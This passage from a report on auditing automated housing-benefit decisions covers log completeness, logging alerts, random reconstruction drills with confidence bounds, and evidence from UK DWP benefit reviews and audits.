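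Averages can also hide a field that is missing everywhere. *Auditable Agents* separates the share of actions that appear in a log from the share of necessary fields that each entry contains. It proves that if a rule depends on a field that no entry contains, nobody can use the log to check that rule, however many entries there are. For example, if the city requires officials to open the tenancy agreement before refusing a claim but does not log which documents they open, 10,000 otherwise perfect records will not show whether anyone broke the rule. The paper suggests measuring the share of rules that reviewers can check using the records, but gives no guidance on how high that share should be.

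An empty field can also mean that a step did not happen. The paper suggests marking the start and end of each step, though it treats the problem as unsolved. In the housing case, the system could write "no documents opened" instead of leaving the field blank.

The city can set up an alert for when logging stops. The simplest version writes a test entry every five minutes and notifies an engineer if one fails to appear, but this shows only that the logging program is running. A better test is to submit a fictional claim each morning and check that every field reaches the log, as long as the city leaves these claims out of its statistics. The city should also compare each office's daily volume with its usual volume, because a fault that affects only West's refusals will not stop the log altogether.

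Researchers are beginning to score how complete records are. *EmbodiedGovBench* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a benchmark for robots that open doors and move objects. Completeness is one of its seven measures, which cover such things as whether a robot's records show who requested an action and under whose authority the robot acted. A benefits office would need its own version of the benchmark.

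### Reconstruction drills

All of these measures can look good even when nobody can explain a decision from the records. A reconstruction drill tests whether someone can. The city draws past decisions at random, and a person who had no part in them tries to answer the reviewer's questions from the records alone, within a fixed time. The drill succeeds for a decision if that person answers every question and a replay gives the original score.

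The decisions for the drill should be drawn from the list of applications, because the log may be missing some decisions. They should be eight to twelve months old, since some claimants complain that late and records may have been deleted by then. The person doing the drill should also request the supplier's records under the contract, because a supplier that has promised access within ten days may take three months.

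Suppose the city draws 60 decisions at random and reconstructs all of them. At 95% confidence, almost 5% of its decisions could still be impossible to reconstruct, which would be nearly 500 people in a year with 10,000 decisions. If 5% were impossible to reconstruct, the chance of drawing 60 in a row that could be reconstructed would be 0.95^60, or about 4.6%.

| Decisions drawn | Failures | Failure rate could still be as high as |
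|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 13.9% |
| 60 | 0 | 4.9% |
| 60 | 1 | 7.7% |
| 60 | 3 | 12.4% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |

When there are no failures, the limit is approximately three divided by the number of drills. If the 60 decisions came equally from four offices, each office had only 15, and its failure rate could be as high as 18%. The city could draw more decisions from the places where it expects trouble, as long as it weights the results afterwards. The DWP's *HBAP Module 6*, which sets out how accountants test English councils' housing-benefit subsidy claims, similarly calls for a fair spread of cases that includes higher-risk ones.

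The calculation assumes nobody interfered with the draw. If managers choose the files, or staff have a week to tidy them, 60 successes mean very little. An outsider should make the draw, and the city should lock the records before anyone learns which files it will test.

A decision can also pass the drill when its record is false. To catch this, the city has to ask someone who knows the facts. A witness told a House of Commons committee how officials sampling state pension cases had gone beyond their own records and contacted the pensioners. They asked, for instance, whether a woman who had once claimed child benefit should have had Home Responsibilities Protection, which helped parents and carers qualify for a pension. This work uncovered underpayments. The city could call ten of the 60 claimants and read them the addresses that the software had counted. Some will be alarmed to hear from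 the benefits office, so the caller should explain at once that the city is checking its own records.

### Evidence from benefit checks

Reconstruction drills for automated decisions appear to be untested, and the closest existing practice is ordinary benefit auditing. Under the DWP's *HBAP Module 1*, an outside accountant carries out agreed procedures on an English council's subsidy claim and reports the factual findings. This shows that councils can cope with outsiders going through old cases. But the procedures mainly check whether the council claimed the right amount, so a file could pass without showing what was on the official's screen.

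Checking claims on a large scale finds mistakes. The DWP's Targeted Case Review programme re-examines existing Universal Credit claims. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) reports that 20% of the claims reviewed in 2024–25 were incorrect, compared with the 24% the department had expected. The 20% figure is not an estimate for all claims, because the programme is targeted.

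The programme is also expensive. Civil Service World's *Fraud and error* reports that it had about 6,000 staff by March 2025 and had reviewed 1.15 million claims, saving an estimated £581 million. That is about £505 in benefit spending per claim reviewed, before subtracting the cost of the reviewers. The figures support reviewing old decisions, but they cannot show whether better records would have prevented the mistakes or made them cheaper to find.

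Some evidence supports using random samples. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a machine-learning model to select requests for Universal Credit advances for review. The National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error* reports that the model was about three times as effective at identifying fraud risk as a randomly selected control group. Without that group, the department would have had no fair comparison. In July 2025, the department published a detailed fairness analysis, which showed that the model referred too many older claimants and non-UK nationals for review. The analysis let outsiders see the problem and argue about it, but the department kept using the model because it judged this still reasonable and proportionate.

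The eCAT reviews described earlier offer some support for well-chosen fields, since the files that examiners prepared with the tool left fewer policy issues unaddressed. There is less evidence for the newer proposals for AI agents. Of the 63 public items that Shi and DiFranzo examined, only four clearly showed that whoever checked an agent's work was independent of the agent, and two clearly described how to recover from a mistake.

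These practices would mainly take up the city's staff time. If each drill takes two hours, 60 drills a year would take 120 hours. With the 162 hours for written reasons, the total is about a sixth of one full-time job. It is harder to predict what the supplier will charge, because a supplier that has never kept its logs for 13 months may ask a good deal to start. A small council with little bargaining power may not get the clause at all.

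If the city could make only one change, it should save the addresses as they were when scored, with their sources, in its own claim file and keep them until the appeal deadline. This would add a few lines of text per claim and would have been enough to find the duplicate flat.
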